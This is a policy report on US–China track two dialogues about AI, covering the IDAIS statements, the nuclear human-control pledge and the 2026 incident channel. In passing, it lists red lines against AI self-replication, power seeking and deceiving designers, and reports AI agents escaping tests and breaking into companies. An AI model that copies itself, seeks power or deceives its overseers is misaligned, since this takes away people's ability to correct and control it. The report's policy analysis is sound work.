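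Some disagreements remained, including over artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at thinking in general. Ryan Hass had noticed that the Chinese members were more sceptical about it. Lu doubted that current methods would lead to it, while Xiao said that Chinese scientists argued fiercely about the question among themselves. Schneider suggested a question that matters more for preventing a war: when will leaders believe that a machine is good enough to trust with a strategic decision? They could believe this too early whether or not the machine has general intelligence.

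The webinar also showed the group's limits. When a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak directly for either army. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI, but the group was still waiting for Chinese ones.

### How it lasted

The dialogue began during Trump's first trade war with China and continued through the pandemic, the crisis over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and several rounds of American technology sanctions. The members met by video during the pandemic, which Meserole thinks worked because many of them had already had dinner together and talked privately between sessions. The group held its in-person meetings in third countries, so neither government had to admit the other's experts.

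Another reason Xiao gave was that both teams thought their governments might not be ready to discuss military AI directly, but that scholars could prepare for the day when they were. She admitted that progress had been limited and that meetings became more difficult whenever Washington announced new sanctions. Asked how the dialogue compared with her original hopes, she said it had built understanding and trust among the experts.

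Outside experts may struggle to get anyone in government to listen. Edelman says a track two dialogue can never claim more access than official talks have, so it has to offer better ideas.

### When officials supply the question

An idea is most likely to reach a government when an official has asked for it. When Biden's officials used track two meetings to prepare for the return of military talks, they already wanted an answer and knew where they would use it. Sarah Beran told KPBS that the unofficial meetings helped settle the form of the resumed talks, but nothing she said suggests that they persuaded either president to resume them.

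The restored contacts have lasted. The two militaries held the fourth meeting of their working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, after a meeting in Hawaii in May, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China had cancelled these maritime meetings after Pelosi's visit. On the five levels of outcome, the case reached adoption by two governments and arguably changed conduct, since officers who had stopped meeting now meet regularly. This does not establish whether ships and aircraft behave more safely as a result.

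A convener can invite both governments to use a dialogue this way without becoming an agent for either one. Before a round, the convener can ask officials in both countries which questions they want experts to examine, and then tell all participants where each question came from. The officials should have no say in the answers.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding between the two governments on AI. Participants in track two dialogues regard it as their greatest success. Shanahan makes the strongest claim, that only years of quiet dialogue made it possible.

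The timing is consistent with his claim. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had discussed AI and nuclear weapons in its early scenarios, and it published its glossary three months before Lima. But the American government had adopted the same position earlier. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of nuclear policy, it promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. Biden therefore did not need a dialogue to persuade him, but this does not explain what persuaded Xi.

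At the webinar, Kahl said the two teams had agreed on the aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, which is almost what the presidents affirmed. The similarity is weak evidence that the dialogue influenced the presidents, because American officials were already using similar language. Kahl also ran the Pentagon's policy office when it produced the 2022 review, so he may have carried the idea from the government into the dialogue as well as from the dialogue to the government.

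Three people with direct knowledge of track two have linked it to the statement, but all of them have an interest in track two's reputation. Shanahan took part in talks on military AI, though KPBS did not report which ones. Kahl, who led the American delegation, said only that the presidents had endorsed a principle the group agreed on. Forrest, who paid for the dialogue, said that the agreement "came from the publication of a common glossary". None of the three named an official who took the proposal from a meeting to either president.

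There are also other explanations for the statement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety China, credits it to the official talks in Geneva that May. Those talks produced no agreement at the time, but they brought AI risk to the attention of both foreign policy establishments. The promise was also easy to make, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear war, and the statement required no inspections and revealed no secrets. Lima was also the last meeting between Biden and Xi, and leaders like to have something to announce at such meetings.

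Both governments certainly adopted the principle. The dialogues plausibly helped, mainly by making the idea familiar to Chinese experts who advise officials, but the evidence does not show that they were necessary. An account by a Chinese official, or a dated note showing that a ministry had received the proposal from CISS, would make the case for their influence much stronger. A convener who hopes to prove influence later should therefore keep a dated copy of every paper sent to a government and record which office received it.

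No evidence shows that the statement changed either military's conduct. It covers the decision to use a weapon but not the systems that inform that decision. A president who acts on an AI system's false warning is still in control, but could start a war by mistake. Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. According to the Concordia AI newsletter's summary, he proposes more detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks, and wants Britain, France, Russia and other nuclear powers to accept the principle too. Experts could do much of the work on those methods unofficially.

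### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at their Woodside summit in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House official responsible for technology and national security led the American side with the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. China's science ministry, internet regulator, industry ministry and planning commission took part in supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

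The newsletter infers from these choices that the two governments wanted different things. Beijing seems to have seen the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used talks on climate change, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. The American delegation complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected to chip controls. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, which the Americans did not endorse. Both governments described the meeting politely in separate readouts but announced no joint statement, project or date for another round.

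Accounts differ on how much technical expertise the two governments brought to the talks. McGuire reported that Washington sent leading technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. Asia Society thinks both governments relied on generalists. It attributes the channel's disappearance when Trump took office to the lack of a responsible institution with both technical ability and authority over advanced models. Both accounts can be partly right, since experts may have attended without belonging to an agency that would keep the talks going after an election.

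Two days after the Lima summit, Sun and his CISS colleague Zhang Xueyu argued in *AI* (Sun and Zhang, 2024) that official talks had become too political, that arguments over sanctions had crowded out discussion of urgent risks, and that the two sides expected different results. They suggested that governments authorise track two meetings before each official round to agree on its aims or at least identify the disagreements. Experts could meet again afterwards to work out how to carry out what the officials had agreed.

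This is sensible, but the Geneva talks also show that a good dialogue is not enough. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had been meeting for four and a half years by then and was finishing its glossary, yet the official delegations still arrived with different agendas. Somebody in each government has to ask for the experts' work and use it. Authorisation has a drawback, because a government that has asked for a meeting can no longer plausibly deny all connection with it. It would, however, give American participants some protection from the Logan Act.

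### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue between their governments. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from terrorists and other non-state actors. According to AI Safety China, he expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. In the meantime, Asia Society noted that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had published nothing equivalent.

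| Date | Event | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet in Woodside | Agreement to hold official talks |
| May 2024 | Delegations meet in Geneva | Exchange of views, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Agreement to start a new official dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators meet in the United States | First session of the new dialogue |
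| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | Incident channel, and another session due in November |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Pledge of more cooperation and, according to Bessent, human involvement in military decisions |

China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to exchange views regularly on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The next round of talks was set for November.

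*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for the channel before the presidents met, and that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. So the officials had prepared the result, and the presidents endorsed it. Hass had recommended this kind of groundwork in July, when he said that the two sides needed matching agendas and expectations before they met.

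Preparation probably helped the Washington talks go better than Geneva, but other conditions had changed as well. By September 2026 AI agents had broken out of their tests and into real companies, so the danger was much easier to see than in 2024. The new talks also had a more senior leader on each side. Geneva may have contributed to the nuclear statement six months later, in which case it was less of a failure than it seemed.

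### The incident channel

According to Sputnik, Bessent said in November that the channel is meant to let either government promptly warn the other about a serious AI incident. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and began attacking computers in China, Chinese officials who had received no warning might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A warning would at least give them an American explanation to check.

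Experts had proposed something similar beforehand. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit to China began, Xiao warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack. Her list of narrow subjects for cooperation included a way to communicate about AI incidents. Schneider's scenarios had explored much the same danger. The case for influence looks as good as it does for the nuclear statement, but here too officials could have got the idea from many other places. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai suggested incident reporting and crisis communication in the same week, and governments have used emergency lines since the Cold War, so officials could also have found the idea in their own files.

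The governments still have to settle what counts as an incident, who receives the warning and how much it must reveal. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan, a researcher there, suggested starting with "selective sharing". The two sides would first share limited information about incidents of concern, including some already public, and expand the arrangement as they gained experience. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought it was too early to treat AI as an arms control issue, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that he preferred to start with standards and guidelines.

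Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the same audience that a good November round would produce a continuing structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible.

### Shenzhen and the November round

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout described by The Straits Times. Bessent made his claim about military decisions the next day, first saying that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and then that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The second version would allow a machine to choose a target on its own once a commander had started the operation. In the Chinese state media account carried by Global Times, Xi spoke only of working together on safety risks and keeping AI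 under human control. Until the two governments publish the same text, it will be unclear which version they agreed on, or whether Beijing regards it as an agreement.

The two sides had by then set 27 November for the next session of the AI dialogue, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News. Their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda, participants and subjects. It is unclear whether the session took place on that date, and no result is known, so the usefulness of this preparation cannot yet be judged.

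Holding these talks within the trade negotiations can bring ideas to the staff of officials able to act on them. Bessent is close to Trump, and He Lifeng belongs to the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party. But a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent's department also helped direct and write the November chip rules. Those are the restrictions that the Chinese officials who deal with him on safety most dislike.

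### Who knows and who decides

An official who likes a proposal may still be unable to adopt it. Asia Society found in June 2026 that the people in each government who could test advanced models had little power, while the powerful agencies lacked the skill to test them. The table shows roughly where each kind of expertise and authority was then.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
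| Cyber threats | National Security Agency; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; National Cyber Director | Ministry of State Security; Ministry of Public Security |
| Control over public AI services | No agency with clear power over the release of models | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Industry and trade | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission; industry and commerce ministries |
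| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Military use | Defense Department | People's Liberation Army |
| Leading the current AI talks | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Vice-Premier He Lifeng |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing advanced models than any other American agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let it evaluate their models, but they do so voluntarily, and CAISI can only make recommendations. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing evaluations.

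The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models under top-secret conditions since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society thinks such weapons risks could be among the easiest subjects for an early exchange with China, because neither government wants this knowledge to reach third parties. The National Security Agency has far more influence than CAISI, but including an intelligence service in a first meeting with Chinese officials would be awkward.

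An executive order of June 2026 tried to bring some of these people together by telling the security agencies to work with CAISI on a secret test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Developers of the most capable models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The secrecy makes sense, but it means the Americans who know most about the test can say little to their Chinese counterparts.

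Several research institutes in China can test models. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing extreme risks. The computer scientist Zeng Yi runs an institute for AI safety in Beijing, and Asia Society will take his inclusion in an official delegation as a sign of how Beijing intends to approach the talks. The China AI Safety and Development Association links such institutes but does not test models itself. An American agency would therefore find no Chinese equivalent.

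Authority in Beijing is just as scattered. The Cyberspace Administration reviews public AI services before they can operate. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that oversees it, so the agency's warnings can reach the top leadership quickly. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology policy, and the army follows AI through its own channels. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but cannot give orders to any of these bodies.

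The foreign ministry is nevertheless the easiest part of the Chinese government for an expert to reach. It has few technical staff and depends on outside advisers. These include a Tsinghua institute whose honorary dean is Fu Ying, the former vice minister whom Brookings approached in 2019. A Chinese participant in a dialogue may therefore get an idea to the ministry within days, but the ministry then has to persuade agencies that outrank it or have their own priorities, and it may not succeed.

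### Where to send a paper

Suppose the participants in a dialogue have agreed on a one-page form for the first warning about an AI incident. It has spaces for what happened, when it began, which kinds of system it has affected and whom to call. The organisers want both governments to use the form in the new channel.

In Washington, the paper has to reach Bessent's staff at the Treasury, because they prepare the talks. It is a small team with little background in AI, so they will probably ask another agency whether the form makes sense. By then, the organisers should already have sent the form to CAISI and to the cyber agencies, whose people would have to fill it in during a real incident. An agency that first sees the form when the Treasury asks for an opinion may object simply because nobody consulted it.

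The Chinese members should take the proposal to the foreign ministry and also to He Lifeng's office or the commerce ministry, which handles the trade talks. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security would need to approve what companies report. A research institute such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory could check the technical terms. Using categories from China's AI Safety Governance Framework would help, because Chinese officials have already accepted them. The framework's 2025 version covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

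Asia Society reports that American officials, including those at CAISI, have had little serious contact with Chinese AI safety researchers. Members of a good dialogue may have known these researchers for years, so they can tell each government who on the other side understands the form and could answer a question about it.

A proposal on military AI needs to reach people with authority over weapons, so it should not go only through the trade talks. In Washington, the State Department's arms control bureau and the Pentagon are natural recipients. The Chinese army is much harder to reach from outside, so the dialogue needs retired Chinese officers or scholars whom serving officers trust.

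For either kind of proposal, the organisers should find out when officials are drawing up the next agenda. Before the session planned for 27 November, the two teams spent several weeks deciding what to discuss and whom to bring. A short paper may influence the agenda if it arrives during those weeks, but a delegate who receives it on the plane will rarely be able to change what is discussed.

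## Joint statements by scientists and other experts

A paper for officials can stay private, but participants in a dialogue may also want the public or the other government to see what they agreed. They can sign a joint statement, let the organisers issue an unsigned readout, or publish nothing. The organisers should decide which before inviting anyone, because a scientist who came for a private talk may resent being asked to sign a statement at the end.

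### Whether to publish

| Choice | Candour in the room | Credibility outside | Safety of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Lower during drafting, because people argue over words they will have to defend | Highest, since readers can see who agreed | Lowest, because critics can quote a signature years later |
| Unsigned readout | Little affected if it covers only subjects and conclusions | Depends on the organisers' reputation | Fairly good, though outsiders may guess who attended |
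| No public text | Highest | None beyond what participants tell people themselves | Good until a leak, when nobody has an agreed account to point to |

Signed statements also take time to write. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the best-known source of such statements, spent the first half of its 2024 meeting in Venice drafting one, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

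In July 2025 several Chinese and Western institutes, including the Carnegie Endowment and CISS, held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. One of the hosts published a one-paragraph readout in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). It gives the subject, the hosts and the participants' home regions, but not the participants' names or any conclusions.

If a dialogue group publishes nothing, the public learns about its talks from whoever speaks to journalists. Chinese think tanks and technology companies held informal talks with American counterparts shortly before the summit of September 2026. Participants told reporters that both sides feared losing control of very powerful systems. But Xiao, whose institute had taken part, also said that Chinese experts were disappointed with Dario Amodei's essay, and there was no joint statement emphasizing the shared fear.

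Organisers can make signing less risky by letting people leave out their employer, as Karine Perset of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, did when she signed the first IDAIS statement. People can also attend without signing. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the 2025 meeting, but IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* does not list him as a signatory, although it lists two of his researchers. Outsiders can tell that he did not sign only because the organisers named him as an attendee. A convener who wants people to feel free to abstain should publish only the list of signatories.

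### What a signature shows

American and Chinese developers might both accept slower and more careful testing if the other side did too. But if each thinks the other is unconcerned about accidents, neither will go first, even if both are privately worried. Guest and colleagues argue that a public text can help by creating common knowledge. Each side learns that the other is worried, and that the other knows of its own worry. One of the three, Fynn Heide, had an interest in the argument. He signed the first IDAIS statement, which came out on the same day as their guide, and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS.

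Sceptics can reply that organisers choose who signs. If China had 5,000 leading AI researchers and only 2 percent feared a catastrophe, an organiser who needed about fifteen signatories would still have 100 people to invite. The list could look the same if 60 percent were afraid, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about how common the fear is. Many of the same people also sign repeatedly. Of the 32 who signed in Shanghai in 2025, 21 had signed at least one earlier IDAIS statement.

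Fear of human extinction from AI seems to be less common among powerful people in China. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, observes that Chinese political leaders and company founders do not warn of extinction as some American company leaders have. He thinks this is mainly because they expect AI that rapidly improves itself to be a long way off. Exceptions include Zhang Peng, the founder of Zhipu, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun. Each has signed an IDAIS statement, though one signature is a weaker sign of concern than years of public warnings.

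A signature is more informative when the signatory had something to lose. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed three of the statements. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, signed in Shanghai. They would probably not have signed if senior officials strongly objected, so their signatures are evidence that Beijing tolerates concern about AI safety. That may interest Washington more than the number of professors who sign. An organiser who already has the usual signatories would gain more from adding one unexpected person than from adding ten more who are known to share the concern.

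### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Accounts of the first meeting differ on its location. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, places it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI summit two weeks later. The organisers' announcement, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023), places it at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. ITU dates the meeting to 18–20 October.

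Four scientists convened the dialogue: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Their partners were Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation. Only four of the statement's nineteen signatories worked at Chinese institutions.

They wanted governments to require registration of AI models above a certain level of capability, track AI incidents and have outsiders audit the leading developers. They asked those developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also called for "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, but did not say what the red lines should be.

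### The Beijing red lines

The second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced a list. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the US government put on its Entity List a year later, co-hosted the meeting. Just over half of the signatories now came from Chinese institutions. They included Fu Ying, Zhang Peng and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Geoffrey Hinton, the Canadian-based pioneer of neural networks, signed for the first time, but nobody from a leading Western AI company signed.

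The five red lines come from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance"; this covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability |
| Power seeking | "Take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" |
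| Assisting weapon development | Give people substantially more ability to "design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | Be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines |

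The scientists described the list as incomplete and planned to add to it. The five lines restrict different things, so testers would have to check them in different ways. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities. A model that could carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack unaided would cross the line even if it never carried one out. The line on power seeking forbids an action, so testers would have to watch what the model does. For the line on weapons, they would have to compare what people can design with and without the model.

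The wording also leaves room for dispute. A company can let its AI help to build a better AI without crossing the first line if its engineers approve and assist. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, but whether this showed an ability that crosses the fourth line depends on what counts as "equivalent harm", and the signatories did not name anyone to decide. They did ask for methods of testing the lines before there was a serious risk of crossing them.

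They also went further than the Ditchley group on enforcement. Under their proposal, countries would adopt common standards, and an international audit would check their regulations. A country that failed the audit could lose access to global markets. This would give governments a strong reason to comply, but the United States and China would both first have to let an international body judge their laws.

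On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from FAR AI, whose chief executive had signed the statement. Officials are often polite to famous guests, so their enthusiasm is not evidence that they intended to act on the red lines.

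### Venice, September 2024

The Safe AI Forum hosted the third meeting with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that owns a house in Venice. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum began as a project within FAR AI and became independent in the second half of that year. The forum says it takes no money from AI companies.

About thirty people signed, including former Irish president Mary Robinson, Zhipu's chief scientist and, for the first time, a researcher at a leading American developer, Sam Bowman of Anthropic. An official from Singapore's technology regulator also signed, so the meeting is hard to classify as purely track two.

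The scientists had agreed in Beijing on red lines, things AI must never do, and in Venice they proposed ways to detect when a system was approaching them. They wanted "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability below the red lines that would trigger stricter checks. A developer whose system passed a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system has a low probability of causing harm. An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and might later check whether countries were enforcing the rules. New funds would pay for research on verification, so that one state could confirm another's claims without learning its secrets.

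Gardels, who co-founded the Berggruen Institute, called this the first East–West consensus on regulating AI as a global public good, but the Ditchley group had described AI safety as "a global public good" eleven months earlier. The detailed proposals for early warning and verification were new.

### Shanghai, July 2025

The Safe AI Forum held the fourth meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 with two local partners, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It finished the day before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened there. The signatories included Hinton, the four founders, Bowman and Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who advises Elon Musk's company xAI. Nobody from the Beijing Academy or Zhipu signed, although both had been represented in Beijing and Venice. Both were on the Entity List by then, but their absence may have had other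 causes.

The scientists again called for red lines, and now wanted them to be verifiable. They also asked for research on AI that is safe by design, so that developers would not have to add protections afterwards. Earlier statements had mostly treated loss of control as a future problem. The main change in this one was the claim that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

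The scientists then took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Around the same time, Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI points out in its newsletter that the official readouts of those two meetings do not identify the risks discussed. The newsletter is a participant's account, because Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

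### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum and an AI governance group at Oxford University hosted it, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The four founders signed again.

This time the scientists focused on people who use AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They expected criminals and terrorists with few resources to gain some of the cyber abilities of states within a year, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate against this. They asked governments to test models before release and delay risky ones, under a legal agreement rather than voluntary promises alone. Trusted defenders would get early access so they could repair weaknesses, and companies that make DNA to order would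 have to screen it for dangerous sequences. The scientists mentioned loss of control only near the end and did not use the words "red lines".

This was probably a sensible choice if the aim was to reach both governments. Chan names cybersecurity as one of the large-scale risks that Beijing has begun to take more seriously, and neither government wants terrorists to have these tools. The drawback is that the scientists used less of their authority to warn about the danger most of them had originally come to discuss.

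The English and official Chinese versions differ in places. Both appear in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news page from the institute that Zhang founded. In English, the scientists recommend that states "commit to prevention efforts", while in Chinese they recommend that states commit to making those efforts together. The English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences do not alter the technical advice, but promising to act together commits states to more, and an official who compared the texts could fairly ask which one the signatories had approved.

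### What reappeared elsewhere

Zhang claimed after Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a source for their policies, but he did not name a policy. Similar ideas have appeared since, though they may not have come from the statements, because the same scientists promote them in many places. All four founders, for instance, also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads.

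A policy that copied a distinctive detail from the statements would be better evidence of their influence than one that shared their general ideas. One such detail is the call, made in some form in the first three statements, to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety. Few others were asking for that exact share, and no government or leading developer is known to have adopted it.

Western company policies seem to have influenced the scientists' statements more than the reverse. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a month before Ditchley, and promised stricter protections for models that could help make weapons or copy themselves. OpenAI followed with a similar framework in December, three months before the Beijing red lines. The scientists acknowledged in Venice that they were building on such policies.

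The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a more promising case. The framework it published with Concordia AI in July 2025 sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and several other dangers. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against them. The framework and tests closely resemble a combination of the Beijing and Venice proposals, and two of the laboratory's researchers had signed in Venice. But Zhou had already suggested yellow warning lines and red lines in July 2024, two months before Venice, so he may have influenced the scientists there. The framework also resembles the Western company policies. IDAIS probably contributed to it, most plausibly to the list of dangers, but the framework is guidance from a research institute, not government policy.

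CAICT also runs a set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. In July 2025 it added a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields", though it did not define those risks, and the number of participating companies rose from 17 to 22. Two CAICT staff had signed the Shanghai statement days earlier, but the Shanghai meeting was too recent to have prompted the revision. One of the two, Hu Naying, later joined the exchange behind Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

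Chinese leaders now speak openly about losing control of AI. In his July 2026 speech, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. The American research institute MIRI quotes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which it compiled to show that China is willing to cooperate. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) used much the same language. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities released a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, with an updated list of risks.

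This language is weak evidence of IDAIS's influence, because Chinese ethical guidelines from September 2021 already required AI to remain under human control. The scientists may have helped officials take the phrase more literally, as a warning about machines that resist their operators, but no published document shows this.

The official talks between the United States and China also overlap with the statements. The Ditchley group wanted governments to track AI incidents, and the Venice group wanted incident reporting and emergency plans. In September 2026 the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, The Straits Times reported. The London group warned about terrorists with powerful models less than four weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing. After the visit, Bessent announced a protocol on the same subject. But new models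 with strong hacking abilities had alarmed both officials and scientists that spring, so they could easily have reached the same conclusion separately.

The clearest acknowledgement of the red lines comes from outside government, in a World Economic Forum (2025) article proposing limits on AI behaviour. The article lists self-replication, breaking into computers and help with weapons of mass destruction, and notes that IDAIS had explored a similar concept.

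All five meetings therefore reached the level of an agreed text on the five-level scale of outcomes. The Beijing and Venice statements may have helped to shape a research institute's framework, which falls just short of adoption by a government. For Ditchley, Shanghai and London, the only other evidence is meetings with officials and later developments that resemble the statements. There is no evidence that any of the statements changed how a company or government behaves.

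### The consensus agreement of October 2025

The National Committee on US-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital-economy dialogue in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The delegates spoke off the record and then published the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). It names sixteen Chinese and eight American delegates, but none signed it individually. The text describes what "both sides" agreed, without attributing any view to a particular person. A delegate criticized at home can say that the text reflects the group's position, though readers will probably assume that everyone listed supported it.

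Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the American delegation, whose members came mostly from business, consulting and policy work. The Chinese delegation included the heads of trade bodies as well as academics. The delegates were better placed than a group of computer scientists to judge what companies and trade officials might accept, but they had less authority on how an AI system could fail.

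On AI, they made several specific recommendations:

- The two countries should agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
- They should jointly promote AI safety red lines at the United Nations and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.
- They should open official talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on making each country's test methods compatible.
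- Leading laboratories and safety experts should hold a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control, protected from "bilateral pressures".

The mention of red lines may be better evidence that the idea had spread than another IDAIS statement would have been, because none of the 24 delegates is listed as a signatory from the first four IDAIS meetings. However, the idea had not spread very far, since two of the Chinese delegates, Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng, worked at a Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan, who had signed three of the statements. The delegates also did not define the red lines, so they may have agreed on the term more than on its meaning.

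They were in some ways more realistic than the scientists. They noted that the two countries use the word "safety" differently, and thought compatible ways of testing models were more achievable than uniform standards. They did not propose international audits or conditions on market access.

The AI recommendations appear in the same document as requests to ease chip controls, create a process for removing companies from restriction lists, and allow joint projects with Chinese battery and robot makers. An American opponent of those requests could dismiss the safety proposals along with them. Combining the subjects is also useful, because governments negotiate over all of them and officials can pick the parts they need.

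The delegates agreed on a text, as the IDAIS participants had. Seven months later, Trump and Xi agreed to open official talks on AI, as the delegates had recommended. The US government also licenses sales of some second-tier chips to China, which resembles the permits the delegates wanted. Neither outcome shows that anyone in government acted on the text, because official AI talks had a precedent in Geneva and many other supporters, and the delegates had already expected the US to allow such exports.

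The delegates suggested a separate AI dialogue focused on commercial uses, compatible systems and company safety practices. Such a group could publish safety recommendations without tying them to a dispute over chips. It would need more AI engineers than the October delegation had, and their employers would have to let them sign the recommendations.

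## Forums where governments, companies and scientists meet together

Unlike a scientist, who signs a joint statement only for herself, a minister who signs one commits a country. Inviting a government also implies that its state is an acceptable partner, and diplomats can quote agreed wording against a rival for years. Governments therefore argue about whom to invite, whose draft to discuss and whether to sign it. A government that expects to lose these arguments can set up its own forum, choose the guests and write the first draft.

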